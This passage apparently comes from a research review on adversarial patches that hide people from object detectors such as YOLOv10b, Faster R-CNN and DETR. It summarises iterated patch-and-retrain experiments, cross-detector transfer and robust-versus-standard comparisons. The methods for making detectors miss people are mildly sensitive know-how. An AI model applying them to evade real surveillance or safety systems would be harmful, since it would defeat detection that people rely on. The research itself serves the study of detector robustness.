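In the experiments so far, the detector gets one round of training and the attacker gets one reply. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) continued the exchange for several rounds with a single detector, YOLOv10b. Because the detector's design never changed, any difference in robustness came from training.

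They first computed a patch against the standard detector. They then retrained the detector on COCO images with that patch pasted onto about a quarter of the people, computed a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated the process. A patch's "order" is the round that produced it. They ran four versions of the experiment, computing either one or three new patches per round and training on either the newest patches alone or all the patches so far.

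For testing, they computed four more patches per order that the detector had not seen in training. Each person had a 50% chance of carrying a patch, and each image had a 50% chance of containing the same patch at a random position as a distraction. They measured AP on people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The standard detector scored 59% on ordinary images and 52% with plain grey patches. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no older ones, the optimised patches lowered the score by a further 10 points on average and by up to 16. These averages understate the effect on a person wearing a patch, because about half the people in the test images had no patch.

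Retraining restored AP only part of the way to its level with grey patches. When the detector trained on three new patches per round without the older ones, it became worse at handling earlier patches. Keeping the older patches in the training set prevented this, and later detectors then did better on average. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect a detector from such patches.

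That conclusion may be too broad, because their training differs from PBCAT's in two ways. The patches stay fixed while the detector trains, so it can learn to handle those particular patterns. Their training also omits the faint whole-image change that made most of the difference for Faster R-CNN in PBCAT's test. *AdROD* (2026) likewise found that adversarial training works when the test resembles the training but becomes less effective when the attack changes. In its example, a detector did noticeably worse because its training had used a different object class and type of patch.

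Bayer and colleagues also tested the patches on 21 standard detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families, none of them trained on patches. When the retraining used only the newest patches, second-order patches did clearly more damage than first-order ones, but later orders became weaker. When the retraining kept all the old patches, the damage tended to grow with each order, though unevenly. Retraining their own detector can therefore help attackers find patches that work better on other detectors. All 21 targets were YOLO models trained on COCO, so the test doesn't show whether this extends to SSD, Faster R-CNN or DETR.

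### Do robust models tell us about ordinary ones?

Li, Chen and Hu could compare heads and backbones only after adversarial training, because their attack reduced the accuracy of every standard detector to almost zero. Their finding may therefore apply only to adversarially trained detectors, and most detectors in use have had no such training.

Patch results support this objection, since patches don't reduce every standard detector to zero. In the PBCAT comparison, the patch attack left the standard FCOS with 53.9% and the standard DN-DETR with 2.4%, although both use a ResNet-50. The head, or the training that came with it, seems to matter a lot in standard detectors. Two attacks on DETR are further evidence that a head can add its own weakness. Attention-Fool succeeded against DETR, and *Corrupting Attention* (2026) directly attacked the attention in DETR's encoder by perturbing the whole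 image.

The backbone also matters in ordinary models. Attention-Fool did far more damage to DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone than with a ResNet-50. The faint background patches computed for Faster R-CNN hardly transferred from one backbone to another, which fits the transfer result from the robust models.

The clothing experiment gives a more direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues tested standard and robust versions of the same detector on each other's textures.

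| Texture computed for | AP50, standard Faster R-CNN | AP50, robust Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Faster R-CNN | 0.03% | 62.65% |
| Robust Faster R-CNN | 4.40% | 5.97% |

The texture that defeated the robust detector also defeated the standard one, but the texture that defeated the standard detector did not defeat the robust one. The standard detector apparently shares the robust one's weaknesses and has others that adversarial training removes. If this holds for other designs, researchers can find weaknesses of ordinary detectors by studying robust models, but they will miss the ones that are easiest to exploit.

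A direct test would pair each of the three heads with both backbones, give all six detectors the same standard training, and compute patches for each with several attack objectives. None of the studies described here did this. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours per patch on one graphics card, so ten patches for each of the six detectors would take around nine days, plus the time to train the detectors.
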